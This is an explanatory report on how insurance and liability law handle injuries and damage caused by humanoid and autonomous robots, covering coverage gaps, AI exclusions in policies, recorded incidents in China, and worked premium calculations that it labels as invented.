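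The 2024 Act also requires the safety standard for self-driving cars to match or exceed that of careful and competent human drivers. Duffourc finds this kind of behavioural standard missing from product liability law, and there is no equivalent for humanoid robots doing everyday tasks such as carrying soup.

### What the burned guest lacks

Someone hit by a self-driving car benefits from a system that Britain began building in 1930, when it made motor insurance compulsory. If a driver is uninsured or can't be traced, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which all motor insurers fund, can compensate the victim. Insurers generally have to pay injured people even when the driver has broken the policy's terms.

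None of this applies to a guest injured by a humanoid robot in a dining room. The robot's owner doesn't have to buy insurance, and there is no fund for victims of uninsured robots. The 2018 Act covers only roads and other public places, and a humanoid is not an automated vehicle under the Act. If the owner has a policy, its exclusions and limits usually affect the guest too. Even when the owner is bankrupt and the guest can claim directly from the insurer, the insurer can refuse for most of the reasons it could have given the owner.

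The guest also has to choose whom to sue. The owner and the maker may blame each other, and the maker may hold the records that could show who was at fault. An English court can order a company to disclose documents before a claim begins, but the guest would need to know what to ask for. IPPR's *Empowering people to hold tech accountable* argues that British civil procedure already makes it too hard for individuals to take technology companies to court.

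Employees of a British business are much better protected. A 1969 law requires most employers to carry liability insurance. Another from the same year treats an employer as negligent if defective work equipment injures an employee and the defect was somebody else's fault. If a restaurant's robot burns a waiter because its maker wired it negligently, the waiter can claim from the restaurant's insurer, which can pursue the maker. The second law doesn't protect a customer at the next table, who isn't an employee, or a cleaner in a private home, where the equipment isn't provided for a business.

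### Whether to extend the rule to robots

The best argument for an insurer-pays-first rule is the case of the misjudged step. A person who did nothing wrong has £20,000 of injuries and may bear the whole loss under present law, because the owner was careful and the robot arguably had no defect. The owner benefits from the robot's work and the maker earns money by selling it, so it seems fair that one or both should bear the cost. An insurer can spread that cost among thousands of owners.

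The insurer is also better placed than the guest to pursue a claim against the maker. It can afford experts, and after ten similar claims it may notice a pattern that no single victim could see. It can recover its payouts from the maker, so a maker of bad robots still has to pay for the injuries.

The cost of an insurer-pays-first rule would depend on how often nobody is legally responsible. Suppose 20,000 household robots cause 100 burns a year, each leading to a £20,000 claim. The owner was careless in 40 cases, the robot had a provable defect in 30, and neither was true in the other 30. Under ordinary liability cover, insurers pay £800,000 for the first 40 cases, or £40 per robot. Under an insurer-pays-first rule, they pay for all 100, or £100 per robot, then recover £600,000 from makers, which reduces the cost to £70 per robot. For an extra £30 per robot a year, before legal expenses,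 30 people who would have received nothing are compensated, and another 30 don't have to sue the maker themselves.

All those numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. Research by the UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, mentions that an AI-driven robot could injure someone but found limited evidence of actual harm from consumer AI products. That is a reason to wait before making insurance compulsory. If insurers can't estimate the risk, they may charge far too much or refuse to quote, and under a compulsory scheme a family that couldn't get insurance couldn't legally own a robot.

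Compulsory insurance would be harder to enforce for robots than for cars. Police can check a car's number plate against a database of insured vehicles, but nobody registers household robots, and they spend most of their time indoors. There is a precedent for compulsory cover for something kept at home, since owners of XL Bully dogs in England and Wales must have insurance against injuries to other people. But that requirement is part of a ban on the breed, under which each exempt dog needs a certificate. A similar register for robots would take a lot of administration to cover a small number of machines.

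It would also be hard to decide which products the rule should cover. No insurer has to pay first when a guest trips over a robot vacuum cleaner or is scalded by a kettle. Supporters could answer that a 30-kilogram machine that chooses its own movements is more like a car than a kettle. That argument is convincing for NEO, but less so for a knee-high humanoid sold as a toy.

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports the UKJT's view that English law can already deal with harm from AI and that no special liability regime is necessary. The taskforce was describing how existing law works, not recommending reforms, so its view doesn't count against a new rule. A court may be able to decide that nobody was at fault, but that wouldn't help the guest pay for treatment.

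Parliamentary committees are less satisfied. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed liability and redress among the gaps in British AI regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that powerful developers can pass liability on to the people and organisations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm. For the misjudged step, that is the maker, so an insurance scheme funded by owners might make the wrong party pay unless insurers could easily recover the money from the maker.

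One solution is to make the manufacturer buy the insurance. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider requiring producers or owners of certain robots to pay for insurance, and creating a fund for accidents that no policy covered. In October 2020 the Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury. The EU adopted neither scheme. The narrower Product Liability Directive made it easier to claim compensation from manufacturers.

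That may be enough if British courts treat bad decisions by AI as defects. If they don't, the case for an insurer-pays-first rule becomes much stronger, and Parliament could begin with robots in shops, hotels and other public places. Businesses are easier to inspect than homes, and many already have public liability insurance that insurers could extend. In the meantime, a British insurer could offer a clause like Aioi Nissay Dowa's in Japan, which reimburses a victim's treatment costs even when the policyholder isn't liable, but it would help the burned guest only if the owner had chosen to buy it.

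## Insurers that exclude AI losses and the gaps between policies

Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, some of the largest American insurers, applied to state regulators to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies while Tokio Marine's companies and Chinese insurers were adding coverage for robots. General liability policies pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. Regulators approved more than 80 percent of the exclusion requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and the first exclusions took effect in January 2026.

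The 80 percent is the share of requests that regulators approved. PYMNTS names Florida, Connecticut and Maryland as the states that approved the most, but doesn't say how many states approved any. A review of state filings by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, gives a better idea of how widespread the exclusions are. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the review found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. They came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota, and 2,369 were already in force.

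Those numbers make the exclusions look more widespread than they are, because an insurer that files one form in every state creates about fifty records. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. Sixty insurers filing once in each of 50 states would produce 3,000 records. An insurer can also choose which customers' policies include an approved exclusion. Joe Lam of the insurance data firm Verisk, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal (2026) in July that it wasn't yet known how many insurers were adopting them.

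### Whether the standard exclusion applies to a robot

Verisk owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard forms underlie roughly 82 percent of American property and casualty policies. Three of its new exclusions, dated January 2026, are for liability policies:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
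- CG 35 08 removes injury and property damage from separate products liability policies, which a robot maker might buy.

The first and third exclusions share the same key wording. Under both, the insurance does not apply to bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code.

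Suppose a restaurant in Ohio has a robot waiter controlled by a vision-language-action model, as the newest home humanoids are. The robot misjudges where a customer will step and breaks the customer's wrist. The customer claims $60,000 (an invented sum), and the restaurant's policy contains CG 40 47.

The model was trained on data, so the dispute would be about whether the robot's movements are "content or responses". The insurer would argue that each movement is the model's response to a camera image and a spoken instruction, and that the list of examples is expressly open-ended. It could add that some robot models are adapted from language models and generate movement commands in much the same way as words.

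The restaurant would answer that every example on the list is something a person reads, watches, listens to or runs on a computer, and that a step to the left is none of these. It could also cite Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, which contrasts generative AI with "regular" AI that processes data and makes decisions. Choosing where to put a foot sounds more like a decision than content. American courts usually read an ambiguous exclusion against the insurer that wrote it, so the restaurant probably has the better argument, though no leading case has yet shown how courts will read these clauses.

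The restaurant's position would be weaker if the robot had injured someone because it misunderstood the words "table four". Interpreting a spoken request is much closer to what people normally mean by generative AI. The phrase "arising out of" may also require only a loose connection between the AI and the injury. Rosanes gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for a single estimate and loses cover for a later claim on that job.

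Other insurers' definitions are clearer. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, quoted by Jones Day (2026), defines AI to include systems whose outputs are "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", and a robot's movements plainly fit. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, showed Lloyd's underwriters a nearly identical definition and a specimen exclusion that extends to any product containing AI that the policyholder sells or uses. Policyholder Pulse describes a narrower exclusion from Hamilton Insurance Group, for systems that produce text, imagery, audio or synthetic data in response to users' prompts. It would probably leave the waiter's misstep covered.

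Berkley's exclusion has the wording most certain to apply to a robot, but it has appeared mainly in policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. Those policies don't normally pay for physical injuries, so the exclusion makes little difference to injury claims under them, but a general liability insurer could copy the wording at the next renewal.

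### Silent cover

Before these exclusions, the restaurant's policy would probably have paid for the wrist injury, even though its drafters had never thought about robots. Insurers call this silent cover, meaning cover that exists only because an older policy doesn't exclude a new risk.

An insurer may exclude robots from its standard policy and cover them under a separate one because the standard premium doesn't account for the losses they cause. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 restaurants at $1,000 each, and 500 of them acquire robots that add an average of $400 a year to their claims. The insurer could recover the extra $200,000 a year by charging every restaurant $20 more, but most of that money would come from restaurants without robots, and a competitor could win them over by not adding the charge. Or it could exclude robots from the standard policy and sell separate cover to the 500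 restaurants for a little over $400 each.

Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. Businesses successfully claimed for attacks under ordinary policies that didn't mention them, so insurers excluded the attacks and sold cyber insurance. In July 2019 Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, told its insurers to make every policy state whether it covered cyber losses. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) explains that the rule first applied to damage to policyholders' own property and was later extended to liability.

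When ISO excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. But Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from state-regulated insurers that would restore the coverage American building contractors lose to AI exclusions. Specialist insurers do sell AI coverage, with limits of $2 million to $50 million according to PYMNTS, but much of it is aimed at chatbots and other software.

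Two specialist insurers, Axis and Relm, have policies for robots. PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots* describes Axis's programme for companies that make or use autonomous robots. The programme covers injury and damage when the AI misjudges its surroundings, and physical damage when a hacker takes over the controls. It also covers lost production when an update or a failed sensor stops the robot, even if nothing breaks. Relm's policy covers injury and property damage too. Neither policy covers everyone who might be liable for an accident, so the robot's maker, software supplier and user could still need separate insurance.

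Lam argues that exclusions keep customers insurable, because an underwriter who can't exclude a risk that the premium doesn't pay for might refuse the whole policy. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects insurers to adopt AI exclusions rapidly, but told Insurance Journal that some would rather charge extra for AI, partly because a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive to businesses that use AI everywhere. Tokio Marine takes this second approach with its robot policies.

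### A hacked robot and two policies that don't pay

Andrew Hill, who leads cyber product development at the broker WTW in London, told Garlick how two policies could both leave a loss uncovered. If a hacker attacks a robot and the robot damages property, the property insurer might refuse the claim because its policy excludes cyber events, and the cyber insurer might refuse it because its policy excludes property damage.

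Suppose a British warehouse company has both policies. An intruder uses a stolen password to take control of a robot and drives it into a storage rack. Repairing the robot costs £15,000, and the rack and the company's own stock cost £25,000. A visiting lorry driver breaks an ankle and claims £20,000. The company also pays £10,000 for specialists to find out how the intruder got in. The total is £70,000, and all the sums are invented.

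The company first claims on its property policy. The broker Lockton's *Cyber Property Damage* reports that most property policies now have cyber exclusions, usually at least as broad as a model clause called LMA5400. That clause, reproduced in Seaman's *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (2020), excludes any loss caused directly or indirectly by a "Cyber Act", meaning a malicious or unauthorised act involving the use or operation of a computer system. A computer system includes any hardware, software or microcontroller, so a robot qualifies, and the insurer pays nothing for the robot, the rack or the stock.

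The company then claims on its cyber policy. If this resembles one that Beazley (2024) sells in Ireland, it excludes any loss arising out of bodily injury or property damage. It may well cover the specialists who investigate the break-in, since cyber insurance exists largely for such expenses, but not the broken rack. The insurer might also dispute part of the lost income, accepting a claim for the hours when the company shut down its network but refusing one for the weeks when it had nowhere to store goods.

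The driver's claim goes to a third policy, the company's liability insurance, where the gap is narrower. *Cyber and Data Limited Exclusion 2* (2025), a model clause that the Lloyd's Market Association drafted for insurers at Lloyd's to use in Canadian liability policies, excludes cyber losses but makes an exception for physical injury and damage to other people's property. Under this clause, the insurer would still pay for the driver's ankle if the company was legally liable, perhaps because it had been careless with its passwords.

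| Loss | Property policy | Cyber policy | Liability policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, £15,000 | Excluded as a cyber loss | Excluded as property damage | Does not apply |
| Rack and stock, £25,000 | Excluded as a cyber loss | Excluded as property damage | Does not apply |
| Driver's ankle, £20,000 | Does not apply | Excluded as bodily injury | Covered if the company is liable |
| Investigation, £10,000 | Excluded as a cyber loss | Probably covered | Does not apply |

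The company bought one policy for its property and another for hacking, but neither insurer will pay for the £40,000 of damage. If a forklift truck had pushed the robot into the same rack, with no hacking involved, the damage would have been an ordinary property claim.

Insurers have been more willing to confirm cyber cover for vehicles than for buildings and stock. Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2025) lists three clauses that confirm cover under motor policies, but its clauses specifically for direct property insurance all exclude cyber losses, some with limited exceptions. British companies must insure against injuries to their own employees, and the only clause listed for that insurance confirms cover.

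A company can close the gap by buying extra cover. Hiscox's *Cyber and data insurance* (2023) has an optional section for "cyber property damage", so a customer should check that the policy schedule includes it. One version of Beazley's cyber policy adds cover for injuries that arise solely from a security breach. Either option costs money, and a company that thinks its existing policies cover a hacked robot has no reason to ask for it.

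### Proving what went wrong

The warehouse company knew that it had been hacked, but often people know only that a robot hit a rack. Yoav Levy, chief executive of the monitoring company Upstream, argues that hacking, faulty software and incorrect setup can all lead to the same damage, and that each cause may lead to "a different party and possibly a different policy". He concludes that a claim has to start with continuous monitoring.

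Upstream sells that monitoring, and the insurers MSI and Nationwide are among its backers. Hinton (2026) published Levy's argument in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* a week after Upstream announced that it was expanding from connected vehicles to robots and drones. Upstream didn't answer when Hinton asked whether either insurer used its data to decide whom to insure, and didn't say how many of the 40 million machines it monitors aren't cars.

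LMA5400 excludes losses from malicious acts and from accidental errors in using a computer system, which it calls "Cyber Incidents". A faulty program or a wrong setting would probably count as a Cyber Incident. If so, the company would get nothing for its broken rack, whichever of Levy's three causes was to blame. An insurer might even try to treat an ordinary misstep by the robot's AI as a Cyber Incident, much as the software exclusion in Adrian Flux's home policy could apply to a dropped pan.

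LMA5400 restores cover for a fire or explosion that results from an accidental error, but not for one that results from an attack. Suppose the robot had hit a battery charger and started a fire that did £400,000 of damage. The property insurer would pay if a bad setting caused the accident, but not if a hacker did. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, but here it could do so by showing that the accident began with an error or an attack, without showing which. The company would then probably have to prove that the cause was an error, which it might fail to do without records.

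The cause also determines whom the insurer or the company can pursue for the money. They could pursue the software developer over a faulty update, or the contractor who installed the robot over a wrong setting, but after a hack they may be unable to pursue anyone.

Useful evidence would include a record of who logged in, what commands the robot received, which software version it was running and who last changed its settings. A copy should be stored elsewhere, because an intruder may delete records on the robot itself. Comparing robots can also help identify the cause. If 40 identical machines veered left on the night of an update, the update is the most likely cause. If only the six at one site veered, their setup should be checked. A single robot veering minutes after a login from an unfamiliar address looks like a hack. Levy makes a similar point about patterns that appear only across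 thousands of machines.

This works only if the robots send enough data. Hinton asked what Upstream can't see when a new fleet reports very little, and Levy replied that robot companies understand the need to send as much as possible. His answer doesn't help an insurer handling a claim from a fleet that sent too little. Chinese insurers, who have no stake in Upstream's sales, have also struggled to settle claims without a robot's internal data.

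### Whether existing policies are enough

Hill doesn't think brokers necessarily need a new product for every autonomous robot. Many policies don't distinguish between a loss caused by a person and one caused by a machine, and a policy can cover a loss from an AI's own decision if the loss fits the policy's basic promise and no exclusion applies. The main thing to look for is wording that requires a human to have made the mistake. Hill told Garlick that AI exclusions are still "relatively uncommon".

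Others agree about existing policies. Madhok, Hill's colleague at WTW, expects most accidents with physical AI to trigger traditional insurance. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) call AI "just another cause of loss" under American general liability policies, at least where the insurer hasn't added an AI exclusion. On this view, an injury caused by a robot leads to the same kind of claim as one caused by ordinary equipment, such as a shopping trolley.

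Hill's description of AI exclusions as "relatively uncommon" is compatible with 2,369 exclusion records in the United States, because Hill was advising British brokers and a filing shows only that an insurer may use a clause. The American numbers still suggest that exclusions could quickly become more common, since policies usually come up for renewal every year.

Hill advises going through the accidents a robot could plausibly cause, checking each against all the client's policies, and asking insurers to amend unclear wording before anything happens. This might be enough for the Ohio restaurant, because one sentence stating that the generative AI exclusion doesn't apply to injuries from a robot's movements would end the argument about "responses". Such a request is realistic because insurance policies are negotiable, as the law firm Haynes Boone reminds policyholders.

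Clearer wording would help less in the case of the hacked warehouse robot, because LMA5400 and the cyber policy's property damage exclusion are already clear. Together they leave the company with £40,000 to pay. For the loss to be covered, one of the two insurers has to accept a risk it has deliberately refused, and it will want a premium for doing so. It matters less whether the cover is an extra clause or a separate robot policy, although a single policy covering hacks, faults and wrong settings would spare the company from having to prove which of them made the robot hit the rack.

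## The record of losses and how a price can be set

An insurer prices a policy from how often customers claim and how much the average claim costs. Nobody has either number yet for humanoids in British homes. Most of the humanoid accidents that newspapers reported in 2025 and 2026 happened at shows, contests and test sites in China, and the reports don't include how many robots performed without hurting anyone.

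### Four recorded injuries

中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) describes injuries to spectators in Xiangyang, Chengdu and Urumqi. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* adds details of the Urumqi case. The evidence for a fourth injury is weaker because it comes from OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports.

| Date | Setting | Robot | Harm |
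|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Science museum, Xiangyang | Unitree humanoid | Kick to a five-year-old girl's face, with the loss of four milk teeth and three stitches |
| 3 February 2026 | Shopping mall, Chengdu | About 1.6 metres tall, maker unknown | Elderly spectator's fall, with bruising |
| March 2026 | Shopping mall, Shaanxi | Unknown | Blow to a child's face from the robot's arm |
| 1 June 2026 | Amusement park, Urumqi | Probably a Unitree G1 | Kick to a boy's abdomen, with no serious injury |

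The Xiangyang case is the best documented. According to 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), the girl was visiting with her kindergarten while an employee of the museum's operator was rehearsing with the robot. The museum said the employee misjudged the safe distance. By August 2026 the family had paid about 13,000 yuan in medical bills. The family estimated its total loss, including future treatment of the scar and teeth, at more than 420,000 yuan, then asked for 150,000. The operator offered 20,000 on top of the medical bills. The two sides settled later that month, but the newspaper 羊城晚报 reported that the operator would not disclose the sum.

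An insurer closing its books at the end of 2025 could have recorded this claim at a few thousand yuan or at several hundred thousand, with no good way to choose. It might also have missed the claim. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) takes its date from the August news reports, nine months after the kick, so counting injuries by the dates of such entries would put this one in the wrong year.

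Accounts of the Chengdu accident differ on how the robot and a spectator collided, which would matter to a liability insurer. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the robot left its planned path and knocked the spectator over. Witnesses in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said that the spectator ran into the robot while trying to avoid it.

The robots in Xiangyang, Chengdu and Urumqi had no physical barriers around them. An insurer of live shows can respond to this by requiring a barrier, but a family can't fence off a robot that does household tasks such as laying the table.

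Three of the four injuries date from 2026, but that doesn't mean robots became more dangerous. The research firm iiMedia expected China's robot rental market to grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows grew tenfold and the number of injuries threefold, the risk per show would have fallen. Four cases are far too few to tell, and the press surely missed some injuries.

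### Videos, near misses and allegations

Many of the best-known "robot attacks" hurt nobody. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) describes a Unitree H1 that malfunctioned in front of a spectator at a festival in Tianjin, but records no injury. heise's *Malfunction* reports on a video of another H1 thrashing while hanging from a test frame in a Chinese factory. Engineers switched it off before it hit anyone.

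In April 2026 a dancing robot grabbed a student on stage at a university in Xi'an. The student was unhurt (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*). OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes the malfunction to interference from drone signals. If that is right, a robot's safety might depend on the venue, and an insurer would want to know what else was transmitting nearby.

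A video from December 2025 shows a Unitree G1 kicking an engineer while copying the engineer's movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) mentions pain and lists a physical injury but is inconsistent about whether the kick did any harm, which makes the incident harder to classify. An insurer would count it as a loss only if the engineer made a claim.

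Damage to the robots themselves seems to be more common. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) lists machines that hit barriers or broke at the waist before the August games. Landymore's *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (2026) describes one that ran into a wall, fell on its back and showered sparks. That robot may be the record-breaking sprinter that snapped in the middle in August, in which case including both reports would count the same robot twice.

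Lawsuits have so far added allegations to the record, but few facts. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, sued the company on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure fired him days after he raised concerns about its robots. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) quotes his warning that the robots could "fracture a human skull". The news-summary site AllMind reports that the complaint also alleges a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gouge in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. Nobody in the case is seeking compensation for an injury caused by a robot, but an underwriter insuring Figure's robots would have good reason to ask for the force measurements behind the warning.

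Injury claims can arrive long after the accident, as a case involving a delivery robot shows. In July 2026, KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reported that a parking attendant was suing Starship Technologies, saying one of its robots knocked her down in the fall of 2023. An insurer that covered the robot in 2023 and saw no claims that year could have wrongly concluded that its price was high enough.

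### Falls and safety standards

A standing robot stores energy simply by being upright. If a 30-kilogram robot, about the weight of NEO, topples so that its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, it releases about 235 joules:

30 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 235 J

A 5-kilogram bowling ball would have to fall nearly five metres to release as much energy as the robot. Most of the robot's energy may go into the floor or its own joints, and a soft cover spreads the blow, so the figure doesn't measure injury. Weight still matters, because a 60-kilogram robot falling the same distance releases twice as much energy.

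The risk of a fall also makes it less safe to cut a robot's power, which is the usual way to make a machine safe. A factory arm stops when someone presses the emergency button. But a two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance, so cutting the power may drop it onto the person who pressed the button. Agility Robotics, an American maker of warehouse humanoids, has designed its Digit 5 to stop or sit down when it might hit someone. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that humanoids with legs are still less predictable than similar wheeled machines, and riskier near people.

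Two international standards are relevant, but neither fits a walking robot in a home well. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry. It covers hazards in the home, but it is not mainly about robots that fall over when they lose power. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly.

ISO 25785-1 is meant for mobile robots that stay upright by active control, whether on legs or wheels. Madhok, who gives the number as 25782-1, describes draft requirements meant to stop a 100-kilogram robot from toppling onto someone when the power fails. But the standard is for industrial robots, so it might not cover a home humanoid. Searches in early December 2026 did not show what stage either the revision or the new standard had reached.

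The research also has gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that standards lagged behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with cybersecurity.

Falls may matter more for repair bills than for injuries. None of the four recorded injuries began with a robot falling onto someone. Three came from a moving arm or leg and one from a collision.

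### A security flaw that could spread

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1. The robots shared built-in encryption keys, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of one. That robot could then take over others nearby automatically. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

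UniPwn is a demonstrated weakness, but no injury is known to have come from it. For insurers, its ability to spread is the most worrying part, because most of their calculations assume that one customer's accident doesn't cause another's.

Hinton reports that since 11 September 2026, the EU has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a full notification within 72 hours. These reports go to authorities, so an insurer that wanted the same warning would have to ask the manufacturer for it.

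### From expected claims to a premium

The expected yearly loss on a policy is the chance of a claim in a year multiplied by the average cost of a claim. An insurer works this out for each kind of loss and adds up the results. All the figures in the calculations that follow are invented to show the method.

| Kind of claim | Yearly chance per robot | Average claim | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
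| Repair | 5% | £2,000 | £100 |
| Total loss of the robot | 1% | £15,000 | £150 |
| Liability to someone else | 0.1% | £50,000 | £50 |
| Total | | | £300 |

The insurer has to charge more than £300, because it also has to pay staff, the broker's commission and the cost of handling claims, and it wants a profit. If these take 35 percent of the premium, the remaining 65 percent has to cover the £300, so the premium is £300 ÷ 0.65, or about £462.

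That happens to be close to what the Hubei incubator paid per robot in 2025, but the match doesn't show that the result is right, because the figures behind it are invented and the comparison is with a single Chinese price.

With an excess of £250, the household pays the first £250 of every repair or total loss. The insurer then saves £250 on 6 percent of policies, an average of £15 across all policies, and the premium falls to about £438.

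Five sixths of the expected loss comes from damage to the robot, and only £50 from harm to other people. This helps the insurer, because it will soon learn what repairs cost. If the true repair rate were 10 percent instead of 5, the insurer would see the mistake within a year from covering a few hundred robots. The liability figure is much less certain.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose the insurer covers 1,000 robots for a year, which insurers would call 1,000 robot-years of experience, and none of them seriously injures anyone. The risk is not necessarily close to zero, because a rate of 0.3 percent a year could also produce this record. At that rate, each robot has a 0.997 chance of getting through the year without seriously injuring anyone, and the chance that all 1,000 do is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 percent.

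The record is therefore consistent with a yearly rate of up to about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of robot-years in a record with no events.

If a serious injury costs £200,000 on average, a rate of 0.3 percent means an expected cost of £600 per policy. Using that figure instead of £50 for liability raises the total expected loss from £300 to £850 and the premium from £462 to about £1,308. A year without a serious injury is consistent with either price. The insurer would need 30,000 robot-years without a serious injury to lower the upper bound on the expected cost of such injuries from £600 to £20 per policy.

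Agility's operating hours show how far away that is. Its robots had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, equivalent to about 7.4 years of continuous running. A household robot might work two hours a day, so the same total would equal about 89 robot-years of household use. Even if no one was seriously injured in that time, the rule of three would allow a serious-injury rate of up to 3.4 percent per robot per year.

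The hours are also of little use for estimating the risk when a child runs up to a robot, because Agility's earlier models had to work behind barriers. The company's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". That may be the right order for developing a robot, and it would give insurers industrial records first, but they would still have to guess how much riskier a robot is in a kitchen.

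### Borrowing from other machines

An insurer with few claims of its own starts with claims for similar products. For repairs, it could look at robot lawnmowers and industrial robots, which also have motors, batteries and sensors. For injuries, it could look at delivery robots, or even large dogs, which are heavy, move by themselves and come into contact with visitors. It would then adjust each rate, largely by judgement, to account for how humanoid robots differ.

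The best-known figures for industrial robots aren't much help in estimating how often accidents happen. Madhok cites American workplace data with 77 robot accidents and 93 injuries from 2015 to 2022. The data give some idea of severity, since the injuries included fractures and amputated fingers. But calculating an accident rate requires the number of robots and how long people worked near them. Many industrial robots work behind fences, and accidents often happen when someone goes in to program or repair one.

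As its own claims build up, the insurer gradually relies less on the borrowed rate. Actuaries call this credibility weighting, and a common formula is:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × borrowed rate, where Z = n ÷ (n + K)

Here n is the number of robot-years the insurer has observed, and K is the number of robot-years at which its own record and the borrowed rate get equal weight. A large K means the insurer trusts the borrowed rate more, or that its own record takes longer to become informative.

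Suppose the insurer trusts each borrowed rate about as much as a record with five claims. At a repair rate of 5 percent, five claims take 100 robot-years to accumulate, so K is 100. At a liability rate of 0.1 percent, they take 5,000 robot-years, so K is 5,000. Suppose also that after 1,000 robot-years, the insurer has had 80 repairs and no liability claims.

| | Borrowed rate | Own rate | Weight on own record (Z) | New estimate |
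|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 5% | 8% | 91% | 7.7% |
| Liability | 0.1% | 0% | 17% | 0.083% |

The insurer now bases its repair estimate largely on its own figures, but still bases its injury estimate mostly on data from other machines. The expected cost of repairs rises from £100 to about £155, and the expected cost of liability falls from £50 to about £42. The premium rises from £462 to about £533, even though total losses are unchanged and nobody has been hurt.

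The formula assumes that the old record still describes the robots being insured. This assumption is weak for humanoids because a software update can change how a robot walks overnight, whereas a car's brakes work much the same way from year to year. An insurer might reasonably give less weight to the robot-years before a major update, so its record would grow more slowly than its number of customers.

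### One bad update and a thousand repairs

The average loss is not enough to set a price when many robots can fail for the same reason, which insurers call a correlated loss. Madhok points out that one update, cloud outage or security flaw could affect thousands of machines, even those owned by unrelated customers, though such events remain speculative for robots.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because some had driven into closed motorway construction zones at speed. Nobody was hurt, but the recall shows how many vehicles one software weakness can affect.

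Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robots, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a fault that costs £2,000 to repair. The robots might fail independently, for example because of worn joints, or a single update might have a 1 percent chance of breaking all of them.

| | Independent failures | One faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| What usually happens | About 10 repairs | No repairs |
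| Cost if every robot fails | £2 million, but practically impossible | £2 million, once in 100 years on average |
| Standard deviation | About £6,300 | About £199,000 |

The standard deviation measures how far the yearly cost typically differs from its average. For independent failures it is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × £2,000, and the yearly cost would exceed £40,000 less than once in 500 years. For the update it is √(0.01 × 0.99) × £2 million. The insurer pays nothing for the update risk in 99 years out of 100 and may think it has overcharged. In the other year it pays £2 million, more than four times the £462,000 it collects from all 1,000 customers to cover every kind of loss.

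Selling more policies makes the total cost of independent failures much more predictable. With 100,000 robots, the standard deviation falls from about 31 percent of the average cost to 3 percent. For the update, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the average however many robots the insurer covers, so signing up more owners of the same model increases the amount the insurer could lose without making the loss more predictable.

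Real fleets fall between the two versions. Owners install updates at different times, and a fault may show up only on stairs. But Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, and several makers may share a software supplier, so insuring a mix of brands protects an insurer less than it seems to.

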